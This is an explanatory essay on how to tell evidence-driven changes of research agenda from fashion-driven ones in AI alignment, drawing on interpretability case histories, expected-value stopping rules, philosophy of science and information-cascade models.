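# Telling evidence-driven pivots from fashion-driven switching in alignment research

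## What it means to change agenda, and why motives are hard to read

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. They disagree about how to do this and pursue many programmes at once. Arb Research, a consultancy that publishes a yearly survey of technical AI safety, sorted the work of 2025 into about 70 of them. Researchers often drop one programme for another, sometimes because of a result and sometimes because attention, money and colleagues have moved elsewhere.

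Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Tomas, leave the same line of work in the same month. Ruth had spent the winter testing its main method against a pass mark she wrote down beforehand, and the method missed it. Tomas ran no test, but two people he respects told him at a workshop that the topic was finished, and the students he hoped to recruit were already asking about something else. If asked why they left, both would sincerely say that the old approach was not working.

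### What counts as a change of agenda

A research agenda is a line of work with a common goal, a common method and an argument that the method will serve the goal. Arb Research uses the term more loosely, for work that shares methods, aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The argument matters most in judging a departure, because it is the part that results can count against. But agendas are also partly social, and leaving one usually means leaving some colleagues behind.

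A pivot is a deliberate move of most of a person's or team's effort from one agenda to another, whether or not the move is a good one. Side projects do not count, and neither do new names for old work, though renaming is common enough to make pivots hard to count. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", a term for research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The narrowest meaning requires a causal account of those computations. The widest covers any interpretability research, and it spread partly because language researchers adopted the label to signal that they belonged to the conversation, though their own field had used much the same methods for years. Counting papers by keyword would wrongly record some of these researchers as having pivoted.

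An evidence-driven pivot is a change of agenda that the available evidence about the agendas would have justified regardless of their popularity. Fashion-driven switching is a change of agenda explained mainly by attention, prestige, funding or peers' choices, apart from any evidence these provide of the agenda's merit. A social signal is any cue about an agenda that comes from other people's behaviour or regard rather than from results.

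These definitions overlap because "evidence-driven" refers to what would justify a move and "fashion-driven" refers to what explains it. Tomas's move fits both if the evidence had already discredited the agenda he left. Neither fits someone who changes agenda because a visa ran out. Most real switches mix the two kinds of reason, so it makes more sense to weigh the reasons for a move than to sort researchers into serious and fashionable.

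### Good reasons and social pulls

Three reasons for leaving an agenda are good ones whatever its popularity:

- Disconfirming evidence: a result counts against the argument that tied the method to the goal. Ruth's failed test is an example, provided that the test was fair.
- A changed paradigm: the systems or circumstances that the agenda assumed have given way to others. Early work on the internal circuits of neural networks dealt with image models, and the researchers behind it turned to language models in 2021, as those were becoming the centre of the field.
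- A better route to the same goal: the old method may still work, but another one promises to get further.

Real explanations tend to combine arguments about the best route to a goal with claims about results. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a researcher describes a lasting interest in the goals and beliefs of powerful AI systems, and says that studying low-level mechanics was only ever a means of understanding them. The researcher also calls the results of mechanistic interpretability disappointing.

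The usual social influences on a researcher's choice of agenda are attention, prestige, funding, hiring and the choices of peers. Saphra and Wiegreffe half-jokingly listed some of these for mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They also cite charities that had distributed millions in grants for such work, student societies at elite universities that discussed it over meals, and a Cornell Tech professor's remark that people about to start a doctorate were most excited about it. Responding to these influences isn't disreputable, since a professor without students or money gets little done on any agenda and may be right to go where both are available. But a grant is at best indirect evidence that the method will succeed.

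### The tools behind the best-documented cases

Most of the well-documented changes of agenda come from mechanistic interpretability, so its tools need some explanation. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, brought the term into public use in 2020, and proponents compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In one early finding, researchers explained how a language model given "ABABA" predicts "B". They traced the prediction to components that locate an earlier "A", working together with others that attend to whatever followed it.

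As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the network's internal activity. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the original activity as closely as possible while using few items. The SAE learns these items without anyone specifying them in advance, and researchers then look at the texts that activate a given item, hoping to find a recognisable concept such as legal language or a request for something dangerous. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that researchers have no list of a language model's "true" concepts against which to check the dictionary.

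A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property from a network's internal activity. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless examples, records the network's activity on each, and fits a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for one group and low for the other. This takes little compute, but it requires labelled examples, detects only the property the researcher chose, and doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Part of the appeal of an SAE was that it needs no labels and might find a concept nobody had thought to look for.

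A report that a method works, or that it has failed, means little without knowing the baseline, which is the simpler existing method that a new method must beat to show its worth. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from those of a trained network, so their scores were poor evidence about what the network had learned. SAEs later ran into a similar problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at several uses where SAEs had at first seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, and got similar results from simple methods without an SAE. The team had wanted SAEs to win, but wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that it had been "initially tricked by promising results" and that the gains disappeared each time it tried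 hard to find a strong baseline.

### Why alignment blurs the difference

The AI systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them. Researchers study today's models and extrapolate to later ones, and two people who accept all the same results may still disagree about the extrapolation. Some think a method that works on current models will probably work on later ones, while others think success today is almost no evidence about whether it will work on systems far more capable than their makers.

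One response is to choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that is meant to show progress towards the larger goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes feedback from such tasks a central part of its programme. Smith and colleagues had earlier reasoned similarly that if SAEs would one day serve ambitious ends, they ought to make something new possible now. The premise is sensible but open to dispute, since some methods take years to become useful. When a proxy task goes badly, the method may be wrong, the task may have been a bad stand-in, or the work may be unfinished. Smith and colleagues admitted that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Motives can therefore influence how researchers interpret a failure. A researcher who already wants to leave can usually find a respectable negative result to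 cite, even though someone who wants to stay could call the same result a fixable issue.

Proxies can also distort what researchers choose to work on. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the story of the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Researchers who gather around a measurable problem may be following evidence, or they may have chosen it because results come easily, and the two look the same from outside.

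Experts have moved in opposite directions within weeks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare Google DeepMind's retreat in March 2025 with an essay published the next month by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who urged more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The results published in those weeks did not oblige everyone to draw the same conclusion. Hendrycks and Hiscott also described the retreat as broader than the one DeepMind had announced. They wrote that DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, whereas Smith and colleagues had said they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, for the time being, while they explored other interpretability projects.

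The field's small size makes motives harder to read. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others, mainly from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. A commenter noticed that the updated dataset had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true current total might be 50% or even 100% higher than the estimate. Even if the technical figure were doubled to 1,200 and spread evenly over Arb Research's 70 agendas, each would have only about 17 people. The actual distribution is very uneven, but on many agendas three departures would attract attention.

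These people also know one another. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes funders and researchers who live and work in "the same handful of buildings" in a few cities and are often friends, housemates or partners. One funder, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. It is also possible to mistake a response to evidence for groupthink. What Tomas heard at the workshop may have been gossip, or it may have been a summary of five failed tests that nobody had written up. And Ruth may have chosen that method to test because doubts about it were already circulating.

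The timing of a switch seldom shows whether evidence or fashion drove it, because interest in AI topics fades quickly. The median topic in *Paper Espresso* (2026), an analysis of trends in AI papers, took eight months to reach its peak and then lost half its prominence within a month. Alignment agendas may last longer than these topics. But when bad results and declining interest coincide, a researcher who leaves then has both motives and may not know which one caused the switch.

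### What the public record leaves out

Ruth can publish her failed test, but Tomas has nothing to write up and little wish to announce that he followed the crowd. If he does explain himself, he will probably cite weaknesses in the old agenda that he looked up after deciding to leave it. People seldom record their own fashion-driven switches, so the public record consists largely of well-explained pivots. Anyone who took it for a fair sample would conclude that alignment researchers nearly always move because of evidence.

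Some evidence is also missing from the public record. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted "surprisingly few negative results" about SAEs in practical tasks, and baselines of varying rigour in the positive studies. Company policy may keep some findings private. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff vetted papers, and that this shaped which projects people were willing to take on. Arb Research uses only public information for its survey and concedes that it mostly captures work that researchers can already write a paper about. The survey moves inactive agendas to a section called the Graveyard, which is good evidence that public work on them has stopped but weak evidence of why.

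Accusations of fashion come mostly from critics of the new agenda. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributing the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He may be right, but he also thinks the agenda is misguided, and people who think that have an obvious reason to explain its popularity by something other than merit. Researchers who switch agendas credit the evidence, but they aren't disinterested either.

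Other kinds of evidence depend less on such testimony. Economic models show when copying others is rational, given simple assumptions about what each person knows. Controlled experiments can hold the facts fixed and vary what people see others choose, though usually on problems much easier than alignment. Case histories provide dates and stated reasons, which readers can check against the results available at the time. Publication records cover very many researchers, including those who never explained their choices.

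Publication records cover many researchers but give little evidence of why they change fields. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 3.7 million computer science authors and labelled each one's main field every year as AI, systems or theory. Of 918,862 changes of label, 53.8 per cent ended in AI. That is a net inflow, though perhaps a weaker one than "over half" suggests, because the remaining 46 per cent includes every move out of AI. The findings also depend on what is measured. Lu and colleagues found that attention across computer science narrowed sharply after 2017, while *Paper Espresso*, which tracks AI topics month by month, found their diversity stable. And the 53.8 per cent figure does not distinguish a systems researcher who took up AI because it had begun to solve her problem from one who took it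 up because the jobs were there.

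## When results justify leaving an agenda

Recognising an evidence-driven pivot requires a standard for when evidence justifies leaving an agenda. Under a simple rule from decision theory, a researcher should leave when the expected value of continuing falls below the expected value of the best alternative minus the losses from moving. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The losses from moving include months spent learning new methods and the half-finished work left behind. A later section on publication records covers attempts to measure them.

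Years already spent on an agenda don't count when comparing staying with leaving. *The Challenger* (2025) applies the same logic to deciding whether to replace one machine-learning model with another. Past costs are the same whichever model is chosen, so they cancel, leaving only the one-time cost of switching and the future gains to compare. A researcher's past work matters only for what it will still contribute, such as skills that make the next experiment quicker.

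### A worked example

Suppose Ruth gives her agenda a 50% chance of being a major advance. She runs a fair test that fails half the time if the agenda is a major advance and 90% of the time if it isn't. Among 1,000 agendas like hers, 250 of the 500 major advances would fail the test, as would 450 of the other 500. Major advances would make up 250 of the 700 failures, so a failed test lowers her estimate from 50% to about 36%. The failure multiplies the odds of a major advance by 5/9, and each further independent failure on a test like this does the same.

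If Ruth values the agenda at 100 when it is a major advance and 20 when it is not, in whatever units she uses to compare research, then staying after one failure has an expected value of about 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 20, or 49.

| Independent failures | Chance of a major advance | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60 |
| 1 | 36% | 49 |
| 2 | 24% | 39 |
| 3 | 15% | 32 |
| 4 | 9% | 27 |

If Ruth's best alternative is worth 40 and she loses nothing by moving, she should stay after one failure. Her case for leaving is marginal after two failures and clear after four. If moving reduces that value by 10, the alternative is worth only 30 to her, and she should wait for the fourth failure before leaving.

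Ruth left after a single failed test, which was too soon on these numbers, even if she was sincere in citing the result. A stricter test could have justified leaving. If a method capable of a major advance would have failed the test only 10% of the time, one failure would lower the chance of a major advance to 10% and the value of staying to 28. An outsider who knows only that "the method failed its test" can't tell how strict the test was, and so can't tell whether the result justified leaving.

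The decision also depends on the starting estimate. A colleague who began at 80% would still be at 28% after the same four failures that lowered Ruth's estimate to 9%. Staying would be worth 42 to him, so he should stay even though Ruth should leave. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and their different choices don't necessarily mean that either is following a crowd.

These figures assume that staying is permanent, but it rarely is. Ruth could run one more test and then decide. After two failures, a free third test would raise the value of her position from 40 to about 45.5, because a pass would give her good reason to stay. After four failures, a fifth test would add less than 1. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses automated research, includes the low expected information value of further experiments among its grounds for stopping a programme.

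### When the failures share a cause

The fall to 9% assumes that the four tests were independent. If Ruth ran all four on the same model, with the same training data and code, they could amount to one result recorded four times. In that extreme case, the chance of a major advance is still 36%, and staying is worth 49 instead of 27.

The case for leaving is much weaker even if the failures only might share a cause. Suppose there was a 20% chance from the start that the common code had a bug that would make every test fail, whatever the agenda's merits. If there was no bug, the earlier failure rates apply. After four failures, the agenda then has a 26% chance of being a major advance, and staying is worth 40.5, slightly more than the alternative, so the results no longer justify leaving.

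The four failures also raise the probability of the bug from 20% to 41%, so Ruth should look for it before running anything else. If she finds it, the failures are not evidence against the agenda, her estimate for the agenda returns to 50%, and she should stay. If she rules it out, her estimate drops to 9% and she should leave. A fifth test on the same code would be nearly useless, because on these numbers she would stay whether it passed or failed.

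Other people's departures raise the same difficulty. In an information cascade, which the next section explains, many exits may rest on one person's results.

### Whether the idea or its execution failed

Philosophers call the general difficulty Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A scientist never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the calculations. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) quotes Duhem as writing that "the experiment does not designate which one ought to be changed."

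The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave an example in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A theory predicts that a thread will break under any weight greater than its strength. Someone hangs a two-pound weight on a thread with a strength of one pound, and it holds. The theory may be false, or there may have been a magnet in the ceiling, damp may have strengthened the thread, or the scales may have been wrong. Ruth's result is similarly ambiguous. Her idea may be mistaken, she may have trained on too little data, or her pass mark may have been a poor proxy for what she cared about.

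The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes two cases in which astronomers kept a theory despite a failed prediction. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year as the Earth goes round the Sun, but nobody observed this for nearly three centuries after he published it. The theory was right, but telescopes were too weak to detect the shift until 1838. Astronomers also knew for decades that Mercury's orbit departed from what Newton's mechanics predicted, and they did not give up on Newton. In this case the theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it. Lakatos thought the astronomers were right to persist both times, because a failed prediction is a weak reason to abandon such a successful programme when no better theory is available.

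Logic alone can't settle which part caused a failure. After surveying the proposed solutions, Dietrich and Honenberger concluded that people who do solve the problem use further knowledge about the parts. Ruth might know, for example, that her code reproduces a published result. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, showed how to use such knowledge to calculate how far a failure should lower one's confidence in each part. The calculation about the bug is a small example.

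This method's weakness is that the starting probabilities determine what gets blamed. A researcher devoted to an idea can begin by distrusting the code, and the calculation will then attribute a bad result to the code rather than the idea. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) objects that the standard version begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution, and offers a different Bayesian account. Smith and colleagues' trouble in telling fundamental faults from fixable ones suggests that the starting probabilities are especially uncertain in alignment.

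### Repairs that predict something, and how long to wait

Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by the results of revising it. In his account, members of a programme protect a hard core of claims and adjust a surrounding belt of auxiliary assumptions when predictions fail. In an alignment agenda, the core is roughly the argument that the method will serve the goal. Members may attribute any number of failures to the auxiliary assumptions. A programme is progressive if its revised versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members only explain results after the event, or if their new predictions keep failing.

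Suppose a team says that its interpretability tool failed because the training run was too small. That defence is reasonable, and it can be tested, because it implies that a larger run should succeed at something the small one couldn't do. If it does, the team was right to blame the execution. If the larger run fails too and the team now blames the data, and after the next failure the benchmark, its explanations aren't helping anyone predict results. That pattern gives colleagues better evidence than the team's confidence does, though it doesn't prove that the core idea is wrong.

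Lakatos refused to turn the standard into an instruction to quit. He argued that programmes recover and that nobody can be sure at the time that a decline is permanent. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend replied that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. He then asked of any such limit, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, the standard never implies that anyone should leave.

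Lakatos answered that his critics had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. He thought a scientist could rationally stick with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as he didn't deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, provided the player is honest about the risk. But he also thought that journals should refuse such a scientist's papers and foundations should refuse him money.

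One of Lakatos's own judgments shows the danger of defunding a research programme because it appears to be degenerating. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reversal "at least a bit embarrassing" for Lakatos's method. Funders who had followed Urbach's conclusion would have withdrawn money from the programme that came out ahead.

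Feyerabend was right that Lakatos didn't tell researchers when to leave an agenda. The expected-value rule does better because it counts what a researcher gives up by waiting. Ruth stops after four failures because another test is worth less than 1 to her, and running it would keep her from the work worth 40. But the answer depends on her estimates, and a researcher who has grown attached to an agenda can keep revising them upwards. This is the main argument for setting stopping conditions before seeing the results, which a later section discusses.

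Leaving can also be partial. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a rational searcher never gives up entirely, even as the costs of searching rise without limit, but may search less and less intensively. It concludes that outsiders should be cautious about recommending that anyone abandon a project. Similarly, an alignment team can move most of its people to other work and leave one person to watch for a reason to return. This still counts as a pivot under the definition used here.

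### Working on an idea without believing it

After one failure, Ruth thinks her agenda will probably not be a major advance, but she is right to keep working on it, because working on an idea doesn't require believing in it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending effort developing and testing it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) uses this distinction to explain how science can change. A new theory has less evidence behind it than its established rivals, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory would get the work it needs to catch up. For example, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren took up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, it was well worth pursuing but not yet acceptable, since most research favoured an explanation based on acid.

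A researcher may leave an agenda because it has succeeded. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, solved its central problem so well that it ended a research programme, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened a field. Researchers therefore don't have to stop believing in an agenda to have a reason to leave it, and loss of belief is not a sufficient reason by itself.

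### When the assumptions change or a better route appears

So far Ruth has learned about her agenda by testing it, but another agenda can become the better choice even if hers hasn't failed. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) likens a scientist choosing projects to a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem mathematicians call the multi-armed bandit. It adds that science is harder because the payouts change with the context and new machines keep arriving.

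A paradigm change can alter the value of succeeding at an old agenda. Suppose developers stop building the kind of AI system that Ruth's method was designed for, so that a major advance is worth 50 instead of 100. Her findings remain true, but even if none of her tests have failed, staying is now worth 35, less than the alternative's 40. The change has to affect an assumption her argument relied on, and saying that "the field has moved on" doesn't identify one. For example, a method for monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out in words would lose much of its value if models stopped reasoning in words, but it might survive a change in how developers trained them.

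A better route to the same goal raises the value of the alternative. Ruth's untested agenda was worth 60, so a rival worth 70 would justify leaving it if the loss from switching were less than 10. The 70 is hard to estimate because people have had less time to find a new agenda's flaws.

Laudan suggested judging a line of research by its rate of progress, meaning how quickly it has been solving problems. He held that it is always rational to pursue the one with the highest rate. His example was John Dalton's atomic theory, which in its early years explained less than established chemistry but quickly gave chemists a productive programme of measuring atomic weights. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule with the dispute over cognitive science in mind, and Fischer adds several objections. An agenda with no record has no rate,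 so the rule can't explain why anyone should be the first to try it. The rate also depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks stagnant if one counts only from after the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but very successful if one includes the twentieth century.

Fischer's most damaging objection for present purposes, made in a footnote, is that an agenda's rate of progress depends on how many people are working on it. A deserted agenda will solve few problems however promising it is, while a crowded one will produce a steady flow of papers. A researcher who follows Laudan's rule may therefore be following the crowd while believing that she is following results. Comparing progress per researcher would help somewhat, though the crowded agenda may also have the most able researchers.

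### What the rule leaves to judgment

The rule requires numbers that nobody has. Fischer expresses the worth of pursuing a project as its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost, but warns that calculating this requires gains and costs in the same unit, a complete list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) accepts that scientists weigh costs against benefits but sees little use in a toy formula. It prefers the approach in *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025), which uses the economic comparison to organise questions about an idea's benefits and costs without calculating an answer. Some comparisons don't need exact figures. If two agendas promise the same gain, the one with the lower cost is the better choice. Ruth's probabilities are invented, but the example still shows that four failures from one set-up are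 much weaker evidence than four from different ones.

Large payoffs cause particular trouble in alignment, where people often believe that success could prevent a catastrophe. If the payoff of a major advance is 1,000 instead of 100, staying is worth about 105 after four failures, and Ruth would need seven failures before she preferred the alternative at 40. Large enough stakes can justify staying with any agenda despite any realistic amount of evidence against it. The remedy is to apply the same stakes to the alternative, which presumably also has some chance of preventing the catastrophe. The comparison then depends on which agenda is more likely to succeed, so evidence can again change the decision.

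Pursuing an agenda may also be good for the field but bad for the researcher. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* observes that a young scientist who spends years on an unorthodox theory risks going without citations or influence during that time, while an established one has less to lose. Someone who leaves a promising agenda to remain employable is acting reasonably, but the evidence about the agenda hasn't justified leaving it.

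Money, equipment and colleagues are harder to classify because they affect the research as well as the career. Fischer discusses the philosopher Will Fleisher's example of a scientist who works better when she eats sandwiches and must choose between two labs with equally good theories, one of them near a sandwich shop. Fleisher thought the shop too trivial to count as the right kind of reason. Fischer replies that it would count if food made a large enough difference to her work, but as a reason to join the lab rather than to favour its theory, since the theory would be just as interesting if the shop closed. Computing power and able collaborators affect research much more than sandwiches do, and a researcher may be right to move to the agenda that has them. Her colleagues shouldn't take the move as evidence against the agenda she left.

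## When following other researchers is rational

A colleague's move can still be good evidence about an agenda, because she may have seen results that others haven't. Tomas ran no test of his own, but suppose the two people who told him the topic was finished had each separately run one that failed. He would then have left because of two failures and Ruth because of one, so on the previous section's figures his grounds would have been better than hers.

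Copying other researchers works well when they have made up their minds separately. Suppose one of two agendas is better, and each researcher has a private impression, from reading and small experiments, that favours the better one 60% of the time. A newcomer with no impression of his own is right half the time if he guesses and 60% of the time if he copies one colleague. If he copies the majority of five colleagues who decided separately, he is right 68% of the time, and with 100 such colleagues he is right about 98% of the time. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) mentions this defence of conformity as a rough way of pooling independent data.

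Researchers seldom decide separately, though. They usually see what others have chosen before they choose, and this can destroy most of the benefit.

### How two people can decide for everyone

In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choosers, so their choices stop revealing their own information to others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) is the standard account. In its model, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

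Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev choose in that order between agendas A and B, each with a private impression that is right 60% of the time. Ana has only her impression to go on, and it favours A, so she picks A. Ben can infer her impression from her choice. He picks A if his own impression agrees, and tosses a coin if it favours B, because the two impressions then cancel out.

Suppose Ben also picks A, but Chloe's own impression favours B. Ana's impression multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, which is 60 divided by 40. Ben's choice is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. After seeing Ana pick A, he would pick it 80% of the time if it was the better agenda and 70% if it was the worse one, so his choice multiplies the odds by 8/7. Chloe's impression divides them by 1.5, which cancels Ana's. That leaves odds of 8 to 7, or a 53% chance, that A is better, so Chloe rationally picks A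 against her own impression.

Dev knows that Chloe would have picked A whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he also picks A, as does everyone after him. If Ana and Ben had chosen different options, their impressions would have cancelled out and Chloe would have followed her own, as Ana did.

| Researchers who have chosen | Cascade on the better agenda | Cascade on the worse agenda | No cascade yet |
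|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 34.7% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 36.8% | 0.1% |

If each impression is right with probability p, a cascade eventually settles on the better agenda with probability p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.6, the crowd ends up wrong about 37% of the time, while a majority vote of 100 independent impressions of the same accuracy would be wrong about 2% of the time. Even for p = 0.75, the crowd is wrong about 19% of the time.

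The 63% also stays the same however many people join. A researcher who sees 1,000 people working on A, and knows that a cascade put them there, should be no more confident in A than if she had seen only Ana and Ben. If her own evidence points away from A and is right 65% of the time, she should follow it, even though all 1,000 chose A.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result independently, and gave academics' choice of "hot" topics as one example of herd behaviour. He imagined 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the people have private information that favours B. The one person whose information favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person's information only cancels hers, so he follows general opinion to A. Everyone else does the same, even though B is almost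 certainly better. Banerjee pointed out that everyone might agree beforehand to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. In the research example, if the first 11 researchers chose separately, anyone who then followed their majority would be right at least 75% of the time.

An expert who chooses early can make the whole field less accurate. If Ana's impressions were right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Ben would always defer to her, and the whole field would be right 61% of the time. If hers were right only 59% of the time, Ben would follow his own impression, his choice would reveal it to others, and the field would end up right about 66% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally that later choosers do better when the leader is slightly less well informed than they are, rather than slightly better informed. They call an early expert whom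 others copy a fashion leader, although the followers are trying to get the answer right.

### Why cascades break easily

Since a cascade is based on the information of very few people, a little public evidence can end it. One published result no more reliable than a single researcher's impression would be enough for the next person in Dev's position to consult his own impression again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect on 1,000 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. An average of one public result over the whole sequence raised the chance of ending in the right cascade from 81% to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%.

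So researchers who suddenly abandon an agenda after one negative result aren't necessarily fickle; they may have joined on thin evidence and been right to leave when slightly better evidence arrived. Cascades can also reverse without good reason. In another example from the same paper, the better option has a 5% chance of changing partway through, but the crowd has a more than 9% chance of switching, because people know that a change was possible and aren't confident that the original crowd was right. A field of perfectly rational researchers could therefore change direction nearly twice as often as the better option does.

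Bikhchandani and colleagues thought that medicine and science had cascades too. For decades surgeons removed children's tonsils more or less routinely without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938 some English regions performed the operation at half the national rate and others at three times that rate, and the only cause anyone could find was differing medical opinion. That pattern fits a cascade, but it also fits local training or habits.

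Unlike Ana and Ben, real researchers can explain their choices. If everyone revealed their impressions as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence would eventually reverse the crowd's choice. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this research, adds that groups also eventually reach the right answer if there is some chance that a member will get evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd. Alignment researchers write a great deal about their reasons, which helps, but they rarely have evidence that strong. In laboratory tests of cascades, described in a later section, people only partly behaved as the model predicts.

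### Counting one result several times

A crowd can mislead even when everyone gives honest reasons, if those reasons all come from the same source. Suppose Tomas thinks his agenda has a 50% chance of being a major advance, then learns that five colleagues have left it. If each left after a separate failed test like Ruth's, his estimate should fall to 5%. If all five had read the same report of one failed test, it should fall only to 36%, because a larger drop would count that test more than once.

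When five people read the same report and agree with it, their agreement adds some evidence that the test was sound, because each of them might have noticed a bug or known of a contrary result. But this is evidence about only one test, and it is weak if they only skimmed the summary.

Repeated conversation has a similar effect. Tomas tells a friend that he has doubts, the friend mentions them to a supervisor, and the supervisor's doubts then reassure Tomas that he was right. Zollman's review describes models in which people repeatedly move their opinion towards the average of their contacts' opinions. They count the same information again in every round, and they give most weight to whoever has the most contacts, whether or not that person knows more. In a field where funders and researchers work in the same few buildings, several people can repeat a well-connected person's hunch until it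 sounds like a consensus.

### Being wrong in company

People in a cascade want the right answer, but people may also copy others to look as if they have it. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who ignore what they privately know and copy one another's investments because they care what future employers will think of their judgment. Copying can be rational for such a manager even though it wastes useful information.

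In their model some managers have good judgment and others don't, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which. Employers judge them by what they chose and how it turned out. Managers with good judgment tend to respond to the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A manager who is wrong alongside a respected colleague may therefore still look capable, while one who is wrong alone looks as if he was guessing.

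Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that this result requires shared mistakes only in a special case. Wanting to look right is generally enough. Suppose half of a field's researchers have good judgment, meaning their impressions are right 70% of the time, and the other half do no better than chance. Colleagues should put the chance that a researcher has good judgment at 58% after seeing her make a correct call and at 38% after an incorrect one.

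Now suppose an unpopular agenda would be worth 100 if it worked and nothing otherwise, while the popular one is certain to be worth 20. A researcher gets a favourable impression of the unpopular agenda, which raises her estimate that it will work from 31% to 40%. Its expected value is now 40, twice that of the popular agenda, so the field would gain if she pursued it. But if she does, she will probably turn out to be wrong, and on average she can expect her colleagues' estimate of the chance that she has good judgment to fall from 50% to 46%. If everyone in her position stays with the popular agenda whatever their impressions, her colleagues learn nothing about her judgment when she stays too, and their estimate remains at 50%.

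The pressure to follow other researchers is strongest where a field judges people by whether their agenda worked and ignores how much success would have been worth. Many alignment agendas will probably fail but would matter greatly if they succeeded, so alignment is especially exposed to this pressure. The damage depends on what employers and funders reward, and some do reward well-chosen long shots.

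Reputational herding and cascades can look the same from outside, but they should respond differently to new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that conformity enforced by penalties gets harder to break as more people conform, whereas a cascade is no harder to break after 1,000 followers than after a few. If researchers stay on an agenda after a public result that most of them privately find damning, fear for their reputations is a more likely explanation than a cascade.

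### Why a field should not always agree

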